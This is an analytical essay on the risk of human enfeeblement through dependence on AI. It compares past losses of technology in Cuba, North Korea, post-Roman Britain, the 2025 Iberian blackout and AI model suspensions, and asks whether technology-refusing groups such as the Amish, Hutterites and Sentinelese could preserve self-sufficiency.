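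The crisis harmed Cubans' health. Adults lost four to five kilograms on average. In 1993 more than 50,000 people developed neuropathy, a form of nerve damage that in many cases impaired their eyesight. The government gave vitamins to the whole population. Anaemia became more common among infants and pregnant women, and more people died of infectious diseases.

There was no mass starvation, however, and some causes of death became rarer. Franco and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2002 the death rate from diabetes halved and the rate from coronary heart disease fell by about a third. When people regained the weight, diabetes deaths rose again. Weight loss and exercise probably explain part of these declines, although the benefit to overweight adults did not help malnourished babies. Cubans also bought 38% fewer cigarettes per person in 1997 than in 1990, which would have helped their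 hearts.

Cuba also kept its institutions. Franco and colleagues point out that people continued going to work and school, and that the health ministry monitored disease throughout. Officials could therefore see the neuropathy outbreak and respond to it.

Cuba was also never completely cut off. If half of the 2,899 daily calories had come from abroad and all imports had stopped, people would have had only about 1,450 a day, even if Cuban farms had kept up their output without fuel. At the worst point, they were still eating 1,863. Tourism and money from relatives overseas helped the economy recover, and Venezuela began supplying cheap oil in 2000. Food intake passed its earlier level in 2002, about a decade after the crisis began.

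### Why North Korea starved

North Korea lost the same patron at almost the same time. Moscow began to demand payment in hard currency, and by 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia had fallen to about a tenth of their late-1980s level. China, which had supplied much of the country's grain, cut its exports in 1994. Floods then ruined harvests in 1995 and 1996.

In a 2000 paper, the energy researchers James Williams, David Von Hippel and Peter Hayes described how the shortages made one another worse. Coal mines needed electricity to pump out water, power stations needed the coal, and the railways that carried it ran mostly on electricity. Fertilizer factories needed both coal and power, and many rice fields depended on electric pumps. A farm could therefore lose its fuel, fertilizer and water within a few seasons, and no single repair would have restored all three.

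Estimates of the deaths vary widely. A North Korean official gave a figure of 220,000 for 1995–98. The demographers Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated between 600,000 and one million in 2001, while Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek, using later census data, estimated 240,000 to 420,000. Some aid groups suggested as many as 3.5 million. The highest figures are extrapolated from interviews with refugees, many from the badly hit northeast, so they probably overstate the national toll. The census data came from a government with reasons to hide the damage. The demographers' estimates, which range from 240,000 to one million, equal 1.1% to 4.5% of a population of about 22 million.

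Lost skill does not explain why North Korea did so much worse than Cuba. Millions of North Koreans worked on farms, and some also used oxen. But Cuba had roughly three times as much arable land per person and a climate that let it grow food all year. North Korea needed a great deal of fertilizer to feed a dense population from a small area of land with a short growing season. Farmers who remembered exactly how their grandparents grew rice would have harvested only as much as their grandparents did, and there were now many more people to feed.

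The two governments also behaved differently. Cuba legalized farmers' markets in 1994 and kept its rationing system working, though the rations were meagre. North Korea restricted private trade and travel, and its rationing system stopped feeding much of the population. In *Famine in North Korea* (2007), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue that the state was slow to seek help and cut its commercial food imports when aid arrived.

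Foreign help still mattered a great deal. North Korea received large shipments of food in the second half of the 1990s, and South Korea began sending fertilizer in 1999. North Koreans also set up their own markets, which the authorities alternately tolerated and suppressed. The famine eased by about 2000, but many people remained short of food for years.

### Britain after Roman rule

Post-Roman Britain is the closest of these cases to enfeeblement, because whole crafts disappeared. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins uses everyday objects to measure the change. In Roman Britain even fairly modest households could own good wheel-made pots, and tiled roofs and small coins were common. New coins stopped arriving in large numbers soon after 400, and Roman government ended around 410. Within a few decades coins had gone out of everyday use,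 the large potteries had closed, and builders had stopped using brick and mortared stone. Most of the pottery found from the following period is rough and handmade.

Ward-Perkins argues that Britain's economy after Roman rule was simpler than before the Romans came, since people in the southeast had already used coins and potter's wheels in the late Iron Age. He blames specialization. A farmer who bought his pots from a workshop 50 kilometres away had no reason to learn to make them. When war and the loss of the army as a customer ruined the workshop, his village had no potter. He adds that modern people are far more specialized and would find it even harder to supply their own needs.

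The crafts did not all vanish at once. In *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* (2021), the historian Robin Fleming describes communities that salvaged old pots and reworked scrap iron because they could no longer get enough new metal. A society living on salvage can look fairly well equipped for a generation, but by then its last trained smelters may be dead.

Chris Wickham, another historian, interprets the same simplicity differently in *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005). He agrees that large-scale production collapsed in Britain, but he links this to weaker landowners and the end of Roman taxation. On his reading, fewer rich customers bought fine goods, but peasants could keep more of what they grew, so a family with cruder pots might have had more to eat. The archaeologist James Gerrard, in *The Ruin of Roman Britain* (2013), also doubts that the break was so sharp. Archaeologists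 date sites largely by their coins and pottery, so they can easily overlook a village that used neither. Pollen suggests that much of the land stayed in use, though some farmers turned from crops to grazing.

Skeletal evidence partly supports Wickham. Men buried in early medieval England were on average about three centimetres taller than men buried in Roman Britain, which could mean they ate better as children. But many of the later men were migrants from across the North Sea or their descendants, so ancestry may account for part of the difference. Nobody knows how many people died in the transition, and estimates of the population before and after are little more than educated guesses.

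Ward-Perkins and Wickham are partly answering different questions. The loss of technique is hard to deny, whatever its effect on the average peasant's diet. Farming survived because nearly everyone farmed, while the skills that disappeared belonged to a few people who had depended on customers, transport and money.

Some of those skills came back from abroad. When the nobleman Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Wearmouth in northern England in 674, he brought masons from Gaul to build a stone church "in the Roman manner", as the monk Bede later wrote. He also sent for glassmakers, who taught local people their craft. The lessons may not have lasted. In 764, about 350 years after Roman government ended in Britain, a later abbot of the monastery wrote to a bishop in Germany asking for somebody who could make glass vessels, because his own community did not know how.

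### Ten hours or more without electricity

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The failures cascaded over about 90 seconds, according to the trade website Digital Substation. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting faults, including poor voltage control. Rising voltage made generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage up further.

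In the Spanish blackout, people fell back on candles and cash while trains, traffic systems, mobile networks and card payments failed, according to News Central's *Three Die in Spain Blackout from Generator Fumes* (2025). *Blackout in Spain*, by Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, reports that emergency medical services were among the worst affected.

The substitutes for grid power were also dangerous. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports at least seven indirect deaths, three of them from the fumes of emergency generators. Spanish media blamed a candle for a fatal fire in a Madrid flat. People who rarely use a generator may own one without knowing that its fumes can kill them indoors.

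The full death toll of the 2025 Iberian blackout is uncertain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (2025) estimates that Spain had 147 more deaths than expected over three days, an increase of 4.2%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35 fewer to 330 more, so the increase could be due to chance. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* cites eight reported deaths.

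Engineers took 12 hours to restart the grid in Portugal and 16 in Spain. They had reconnected almost half of the affected area by 10 p.m. Hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco helped them, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators.

Explaining the failure took much longer than restoring power. ENTSO-E's 49-member expert panel published its final report in March 2026, nearly 11 months after the blackout ended. The engineers on duty had known how to restart the grid without knowing exactly why it had failed. Operators of an AI-run grid who had kept only written restart instructions might also restore power quickly, then see the grid fail again because nobody could find the fault.

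### Losing an AI model

The first test of a sudden loss of AI came at the start of April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists compared software developers in Italy with those in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian developers who belonged to an organization were about 50% less likely to release new software in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, but then recovered. However, releases are rare, other measures of output did not change significantly, and developers without an organization showed no such fall.

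Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users over the first four working days. Overall output did not change significantly, but developers resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users produced slightly more code and had more of it accepted. The two economists suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing beginners down, which is plausible for the ChatGPT of 2023.

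*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana et al., 2025), a longer study, reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and that beginners had benefited most from having it. Developers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less. This suggests that AI had been helping people learn, though someone who uses a language with ChatGPT's help may not be able to write it alone.

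The results probably differ because the studies used different periods, comparison countries and measures of output. Neither study can show what happens when people have no alternative, because GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, and other chatbots still worked in Italy, and searches for software to get round the ban rose sharply. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so almost everyone who lost it had learned to program without it.

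A second test came in June 2026, when the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone on June 12, within hours of receiving the order (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models kept working. Fable 5 returned on July 1, while access to Mythos 5, which only selected organizations had ever had, came back in stages (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

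*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured how the suspension of Fable 5 affected 297 developers who had used it, and compared them with 8,908 who had used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, throughout. While Fable 5 was available, 82% of the first group's labelled code changes named it. During the suspension, fewer than 1% did, and about three-quarters named Opus 4.8. The share of changes that developers added to their projects within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, and the 95% interval (−1.4 to +4.3) includes zero.

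This measure could have missed a real loss. Developers already added more than 90% of their proposed changes before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of those additions, the person who proposed the change had also approved it 95% of the time. The suspension is also a very weak test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for developers to forget how to program.

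Similar capabilities were easy to find elsewhere, which *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) gives as one reason the restriction was hard to sustain. A country could still lose access to a model again with little warning. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto American licensing system for AI models, under a framework that the government had not made public by October.

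Short outages show some of what happens when the interruption is less orderly. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, compares them with public records of automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It stayed low for two more days and then rebounded to 123%, leaving about 15% fewer releases than usual over the four days. Programs already in use kept trading. A loss of AI could likewise leave machines running for a while but stop people from changing or repairing them. Because everything still worked, the public might not realize how little time it had.

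### A cut-off with nobody outside it

The table puts the cases side by side. The estimates of deaths in North Korea are the demographers'.

| Case | What people lost, and how fast | Who still had older skills | Outside help | Deaths | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Soviet fuel, food and farm supplies, over several years | Small farmers who used oxen | Continued imports, later Venezuelan oil | No mass starvation, but more from infections | About ten years |
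| North Korea | Fuel, fertilizer and electricity, over a few years | Millions of farmers | Food aid and fertilizer, much of it late | 240,000 to one million | Partial by about 2000 |
| Post-Roman Britain | Coins, fine pottery and masonry, over a few decades | Farmers, but few craft specialists | Masons and glassmakers from Gaul, after more than 250 years | Unknown | Centuries |
| Iberian blackout | Electricity, in about 90 seconds | Grid engineers | Power from France and Morocco | Seven or eight reported, possibly many more | 12 to 16 hours |
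| Italian ChatGPT ban | One chatbot, overnight | Nearly all its users | Other AI tools | None known | Four weeks until access returned |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Two AI models, within hours | Nearly all their users | Older and rival models | None known | 19 days until Fable 5 returned |

How quickly a society loses a technology is a poor predictor of the damage. A slow loss helps only if people use the time to adapt. Britain lost its crafts over decades and took centuries to recover them. Spain's grid collapsed in 90 seconds but was running again the next morning, because the country had engineers, working power stations and connected neighbours.

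In a worldwide cut-off, no outside region could help as France and Gaul did. Some recovery would still be possible. Engineers could use hydroelectric plants that start without outside power to restore a grid piece by piece, though more slowly than in Spain. Cuban farmers likewise trained their oxen without foreign experts. But both groups included people who knew the older method, and the worst case assumes that nobody does.

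Britain is the only one of these societies that came near that condition, and an enfeebled world could be worse off. Britons could still grow food after they lost their potters and masons. The best comparison might be a Britain that had lost its farmers too, with the same losses in Gaul.

Remembering would not be enough either, as North Korea showed. In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and his colleagues estimated that synthetic fertilizer fed nearly half the world's population. Older ways of farming could not quickly replace it, however well people knew them. If a worldwide failure killed the same share of people as the North Korean famine did by the demographers' estimates, the toll among eight billion people would be:

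1.1% to 4.5% of 8 billion ≈ 90 million to 360 million.

The real number could be much higher, because North Korea received food from countries that still had plenty. It could also be lower, because the fuel, fertilizer and factories would still be there. If a few hundred people could work out how to run a chemical plant by hand, they might supply a whole region. Cuba could not have solved its problem that way, because it lacked diesel for its tractors.

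The world would also have to lose all its AI at once, perhaps because a war destroyed the data centres or every system shared the same software fault. Otherwise the places where AI still worked could help the others, much as France sent power to Spain.

Even the British case falls well short of an existential catastrophe, because the lost crafts eventually returned. But Biscop could send to Gaul for masons because people there had never stopped building in stone. After a worldwide loss, only communities that had never handed the work to machines would still have the skills to teach others.

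## Could communities that refuse technology preserve self-sufficiency?

Humanity loses a skill completely only when nobody is left who can practise or teach it. If 99.9% of people came to depend on AI for everything, the remaining 0.1% would be about eight million people, and their descendants could teach the others or eventually outnumber them. The survivors outside the Machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" may have been such a group. A few communities that chose which technologies to refuse might therefore keep enfeeblement from becoming permanent, even if everyone else ignored the danger.

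How self-sufficient these communities could remain depends on what their members still know. A band of hunters on a remote island could keep the human species alive. A community of farmers and blacksmiths could also feed a village and make many of its tools. But neither group would understand an advanced civilization well enough to run or question it, so they couldn't restart a national power grid or find a mistake in a budget written by an AI system.

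### How an Amish district chooses its tools

The Amish are a Christian group of Swiss and German origin who began settling in Pennsylvania in the early 1700s. *Amish Population Profile 2026*, from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026. They belong to 3,285 districts, congregations of 20 to 40 households that each set their own rules.

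Old Order Amish may not own cars, televisions or personal computers, connect their homes to the electricity grid, or attend high school. These rules are part of the Ordnung, German for "order". According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, the rules are usually unwritten, and members affirm them twice a year before communion. Members promise to obey them when they are baptized as young adults, and the church can excommunicate those who break the promise.

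New devices often arrive before there is a rule about them. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, told the Illinois broadcaster WILL that members try things first and leaders decide later whether they are acceptable. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* explains that the bishop's main power is to decide which questions come to a vote, rather than simply to impose rules.

When the Amish consider a tool, they mostly ask what it will do to the community. Peaceful Societies quotes a minister who described church councils discussing what each new invention or trend would do to the Amish "as a people". They may ride in a neighbour's car, but if every family owned one, people would live and work further apart. Steven Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) explains that grid electricity is a problem because it lets people easily plug in anything. A battery can run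 a lamp or a cash register without making it as easy to add other devices.

The media scholar Lindsay Ems spent three years studying Amish communities. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews every day. The crews needed to make calls, but ministers worried that mobile phones would lead to secret text messages and pornography. So the settlement adopted the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network. It runs on power from a vehicle, cannot send texts or go online, and is awkward to carry, so the crew shares it and everyone hears the conversation.

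A rule that covers the whole district removes some of the competitive pressure to adopt a tool, because a builder's Amish rivals have to follow it too, but the builder still faces pressure from rivals outside the church. Enforcement is also loose. Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone even though their church forbade it.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

In spring 2026 the journalist Erik German visited Holmes County, Ohio, for New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). He met the Wengerds, an extended family whose church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. When Lewis Wengerd needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer nearby, he called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone.

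Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* passes on estimates by the historian Marcus Yoder that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, that would be at most:

40,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2,000.

These are one man's guesses, and Holmes County is less strict than many other settlements. Most Amish people have probably never used a chatbot.

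The reasons for using AI are more worrying than the numbers. Harrison Dupré, in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, quotes Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metal-fabrication company, as saying he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John uses AI only at work and goes home to ride a horse or feed chickens. That may protect his evenings, but not the skills he uses at work.

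The Amish test for new technology is meant to protect families and the home, not to prevent deskilling. A district could reasonably approve a chatbot that drafts contracts in a shop office, because it doesn't scatter families or bring pornography into the home, but thirty years later perhaps no one in the district could write a contract without it.

### What the Amish can still do

Many Amish people can plough with horses, milk by hand, preserve food and build a barn. Amish mechanics also design machines that comply with their communities' rules on technology. People use these skills in their ordinary work, so they don't need practice drills to maintain them, and children learn by helping their parents.

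Fewer Amish people farm than outsiders tend to think. Ericksen (1980) reported that about half of the Amish men in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, did not farm, though some of these had retired and passed their farms to their children. In some communities today, fewer than 10% of households earn their main income from farming, according to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*. Others make furniture, build houses or work in factories, and in northern Indiana many Amish men assemble recreational vehicles. A man who does this and keeps a few animals still knows more about growing food than most city dwellers, but he might struggle to feed his family through a winter without shops.

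### Hutterites and Sentinelese

The Hutterites, another Christian group from central Europe, reject private property but accept machinery. Roughly 50,000 of them live in colonies on the Canadian prairies and the northern plains of the United States. Members of a colony own its land and equipment together, eat together, and split into two colonies when they number about 150. They farm with large modern tractors and computer-controlled barns, which makes them more productive than the Amish, but they would be worse off than the Amish without fuel and spare parts. Their faith would not clearly forbid AI-run tractors if these became standard.

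The Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, live by hunting, fishing and gathering. Their population is unknown, but estimates usually range from about 50 to 200. They have repeatedly driven visitors away, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally. They need no food, fuel or advice from outsiders, so a worldwide failure of AI would probably make no difference to their lives.

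That independence comes with a very small range of skills. As far as anyone can tell, the Sentinelese do not farm or smelt metal. If they were the only people left, humanity would survive but would have to rediscover nearly everything else.

### Could 400,000 people become 12.8 million?

The Young Center says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. They have large families, with five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church. If 400,000 people doubled every 20 years, there would be five doublings in a century:

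400,000 × 2⁵ = 12.8 million.

The pace is conceivable. *Q&A* (Yu, 2026) reports that the Amish grew from several thousand in 1910 to a quarter of a million a century later. Growth seems to have slowed since. The Young Center's figures for 2017 to 2026 imply a doubling time of about 22 years, and the latest annual increase, 10,245 people, implies one of 28 years. At that rate, 400,000 people would grow to only about 4.7 million in a century. But a single year is weak evidence, especially since the number of districts rose by 5.5% that year.

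The Hutterites show how badly such a projection can fail. In 1950 there were about 8,500 of them, and their population was growing by roughly 4% a year, among the fastest rates ever recorded. At that rate there would have been about 160,000 by 2025, but their families became much smaller, and the actual number was less than a third of that.

Amish families might shrink too. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018) discusses records from Geauga County, Ohio, where women born in the first half of the twentieth century had more than seven children on average and later generations had fewer. *Amish fertility in the United States* puts the recent national rate at around six, with signs of a decline. But the rate rose among households without phones between the early 2000s and 2020–21, so the strictest groups may keep growing fastest. Outside influence also seems to matter,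 since *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) found a link between births and neighbours' beliefs in Holmes County. Jabberwocking's *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is even partly right, the projection assumes that Amish women will go on accepting this for another century.

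Growth also depends on children staying. If couples have five children and 85% of them join the church, an average of 4.25 new members replace each pair of parents. If only 40% joined, each couple would be replaced by just two new members, and growth would stop even before allowing for early deaths.

Land is another limit, though perhaps not an absolute one. If every household of seven had an 80-acre farm, 12.8 million people would need about 146 million acres, roughly a sixth of American farmland. They would have to buy most of it from people who might not want to sell. Many would probably take jobs in towns instead, where it is harder to keep a separate culture.

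### What they get from outside

None of the three groups is as isolated as it looks.

| | Amish | Hutterites | Sentinelese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | Buy steel, tools and engines | Buy tractors and other machinery | Salvage iron from shipwrecks |
| Medicine | Hospitals and manufactured drugs | Hospitals and manufactured drugs | No known outside care |
| Markets | Sell furniture, buildings, milk and labor | Sell grain and livestock | None |
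| Land and law | American and Canadian property law | American and Canadian property law | Indian law bans visitors |
| Protection | National armies and police | National armies and police | Their own weapons and Indian patrols |

The Amish could probably manage without new steel for a long time. An abandoned industrial country would contain enormous amounts of scrap, and Amish blacksmiths could rework it as people did in post-Roman Britain. They would run short of engines, batteries and tyres sooner. They could also survive without outside customers, but families who now earn wages would have to find land and start farming quickly.

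Medicine would be much harder to replace. Anabaptist World's *Two Amish infants die in Pennsylvania measles-associated cases* (2026) reports that two unvaccinated babies with measles died in Lancaster County that August. Amish parents can choose vaccines made by outsiders, but no Amish community could make its own. Some Amish children also have rare inherited diseases that doctors diagnose with genetic tests and treat with special diets. Without outside hospitals, many of these children would die.

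The Amish also refuse to fight, so they would not defend their food by force, and many live within a day or two's walk of a large city. If the machines that feed Philadelphia stopped, hungry people would reach the Amish farms of Lancaster County long before they learned to farm. There is now about one Amish person, children included, for every 800 Americans, so the Amish could not feed or teach so many people even if they were willing.

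### Hanson's refuges and Beckstead's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed preserving such skills deliberately. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), he assumes that humanity could recover from about 100 survivors living close together, since groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. So few people could not run a factory and might not be able to sustain a farming society. They would have to start by hunting and gathering, farm once there were enough of them, and return to industry much later. Hanson estimates that they could regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years of reaching the growth rate of early farmers.

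Hanson therefore suggests stocking a hidden refuge, perhaps deep in a mine, with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. They could take turns there and spend the rest of their time in a protected region, living simply and practising their skills. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury accused him of wanting to imprison and enslave people. In *Bizarre Accusations*, he replied that he meant to hire volunteers and pay them.

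In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead is doubtful about refuges. He points out that a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then do something for recovery that others cannot. Many disasters would either kill the people in the refuge or leave so many survivors outside that nobody would need it. Even in a social collapse, the refuge would contain only a small share of the world's surviving farmers and hunters. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already serve as unintended refuges.

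Enfeeblement would weaken the objection that plenty of farmers would survive elsewhere, because the refuge might hold nearly all the remaining farmers. But Beckstead also doubts that peoples who have avoided advanced technology would rebuild an industrial civilization, which is a bigger problem if nobody else could help.

Beckstead also leaves slow, harmful cultural changes out of his analysis, partly because he expects refuges to do little about them. That seems right if the machines keep working, since the collapse that people in a mine were preparing for would not happen.

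### Inheriting the world by having children

Hanson's other argument does not depend on a disaster. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, published on Overcoming Bias, he notes that birth rates have been falling worldwide and expects any recovery to come from groups that have many children and keep them from joining the surrounding culture, because a group with many children still won't grow if they leave.

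Suppose 340 million other Americans halved in number every 60 years while 421,200 Amish kept doubling every 20. The ratio between them would shift by a factor of two every 15 years, and it would need to do so about 9.7 times for the groups to become equal:

9.7 × 15 ≈ 145 years.

This ignores immigration and assumes that both trends last, which the Hutterite example gives reason to doubt.

Hanson argues in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* (Overcoming Bias) that such groups could win. He expects a smaller population to innovate less, so communities that reject new technology would give up less. But he makes an exception if people first develop AI with fully general abilities, and the enfeeblement argument assumes something close to that. If machines keep inventing things while the population shrinks, communities that refuse them will give up more every year. The Amish could also become a majority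 and still have little power over an economy that no longer needed anyone's labor.

### Refusal by permission

American law accommodates the Amish way of life. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to high school. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* also lists exemptions from military service and from Social Security, the federal pension system. These accommodations all depend on the goodwill of a much larger population. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* quotes a source who warns that a tolerated minority should not "get too big or too visible" and says the Amish have become both.

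Majorities have not always tolerated the Hutterites. During the First World War, two Hutterite conscripts died after harsh treatment in American military prisons, and most colonies moved to Canada. In 1942 Alberta banned land sales to Hutterites, and until the early 1970s it restricted where new colonies could buy land. Hanson fears that a declining but powerful majority might similarly force fertile, insular groups to adopt its own habits.

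A government could also end a community's refusal of technology without meaning to. An Amish family that grows all its own food still owes property tax in dollars. If AI-run factories made better furniture for a tenth of the price, and AI-run farms sold milk for less than the family could, it might have nothing left to sell. It would then have to accept the machines, lose the land or ask for an exemption.

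The Sentinelese have the least control over their future. India forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles of their island and could change that rule without their knowing. Their neighbours, the Great Andamanese, numbered in the thousands when the British established a penal colony in the islands in 1858. Disease and violence reduced them to a few dozen within about a century.

### Would they want to rebuild?

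Even if such a community inherited the world, it might not restore what the rest of humanity had lost. The Amish deliberately end formal schooling at about 14, and many of them believe that limits make people happier. They might be glad the AI age was over, much as the Erewhonians were glad to be rid of their machines. If ten billion people farmed with horses for a million years, they would not be enfeebled, but their situation would be permanent stagnation by Bostrom's definition.

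Hanson compares the situation to that of monks choosing which Roman books to copy. He suggests working out which parts of modern knowledge an Amish-like culture would value for its own reasons, then making each part simple, cheap and easy to try on its own. A manual on preventing infection would be more likely to be adopted than one on designing computer chips. He advises against hiding democratic or individualist ideas in this material, because the recipients would notice and might reject all of it.

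Cultures also change over such long periods. The Amish have existed only since 1693, and nobody can say what their descendants will want in the year 4000. Some Amish already leave. If 15% of each generation does, a growing community would keep producing people who knew how to farm and were free to study engineering, though they would still need someone to teach them engineering.

### A community that refused only AI

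A community that wanted to preserve the ability to run or question an advanced civilization would have to refuse AI but keep universities, hospitals and power stations. There are slightly fewer Icelanders than Amish, yet Iceland trains doctors and engineers and runs its own electricity grid. So the Amish lack engineers because of how they educate their children, not because there are too few of them. But Iceland imports its cars, computers and most of its medicines, so even a community of that size would need trading partners or a large stock of spare parts.

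Such a community could vet each new tool as the Amish do, but by asking whether members could still do the work without it and whether someone was teaching the next generation how. It might allow an AI system to check scans for cancer, for example, if its own doctors examined every scan first. Governments could pay for the extra staff as a form of insurance, and the community would then not have to earn that money in competition with AI.

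Such a community would probably find it hardest to keep its children. Amish parents can offer a shared faith, a close community and an early start in useful work. Parents in a community of engineers would have to persuade a 17-year-old to spend eight years learning to run a power grid, even though machines across the border did it better and she could leave at any time.
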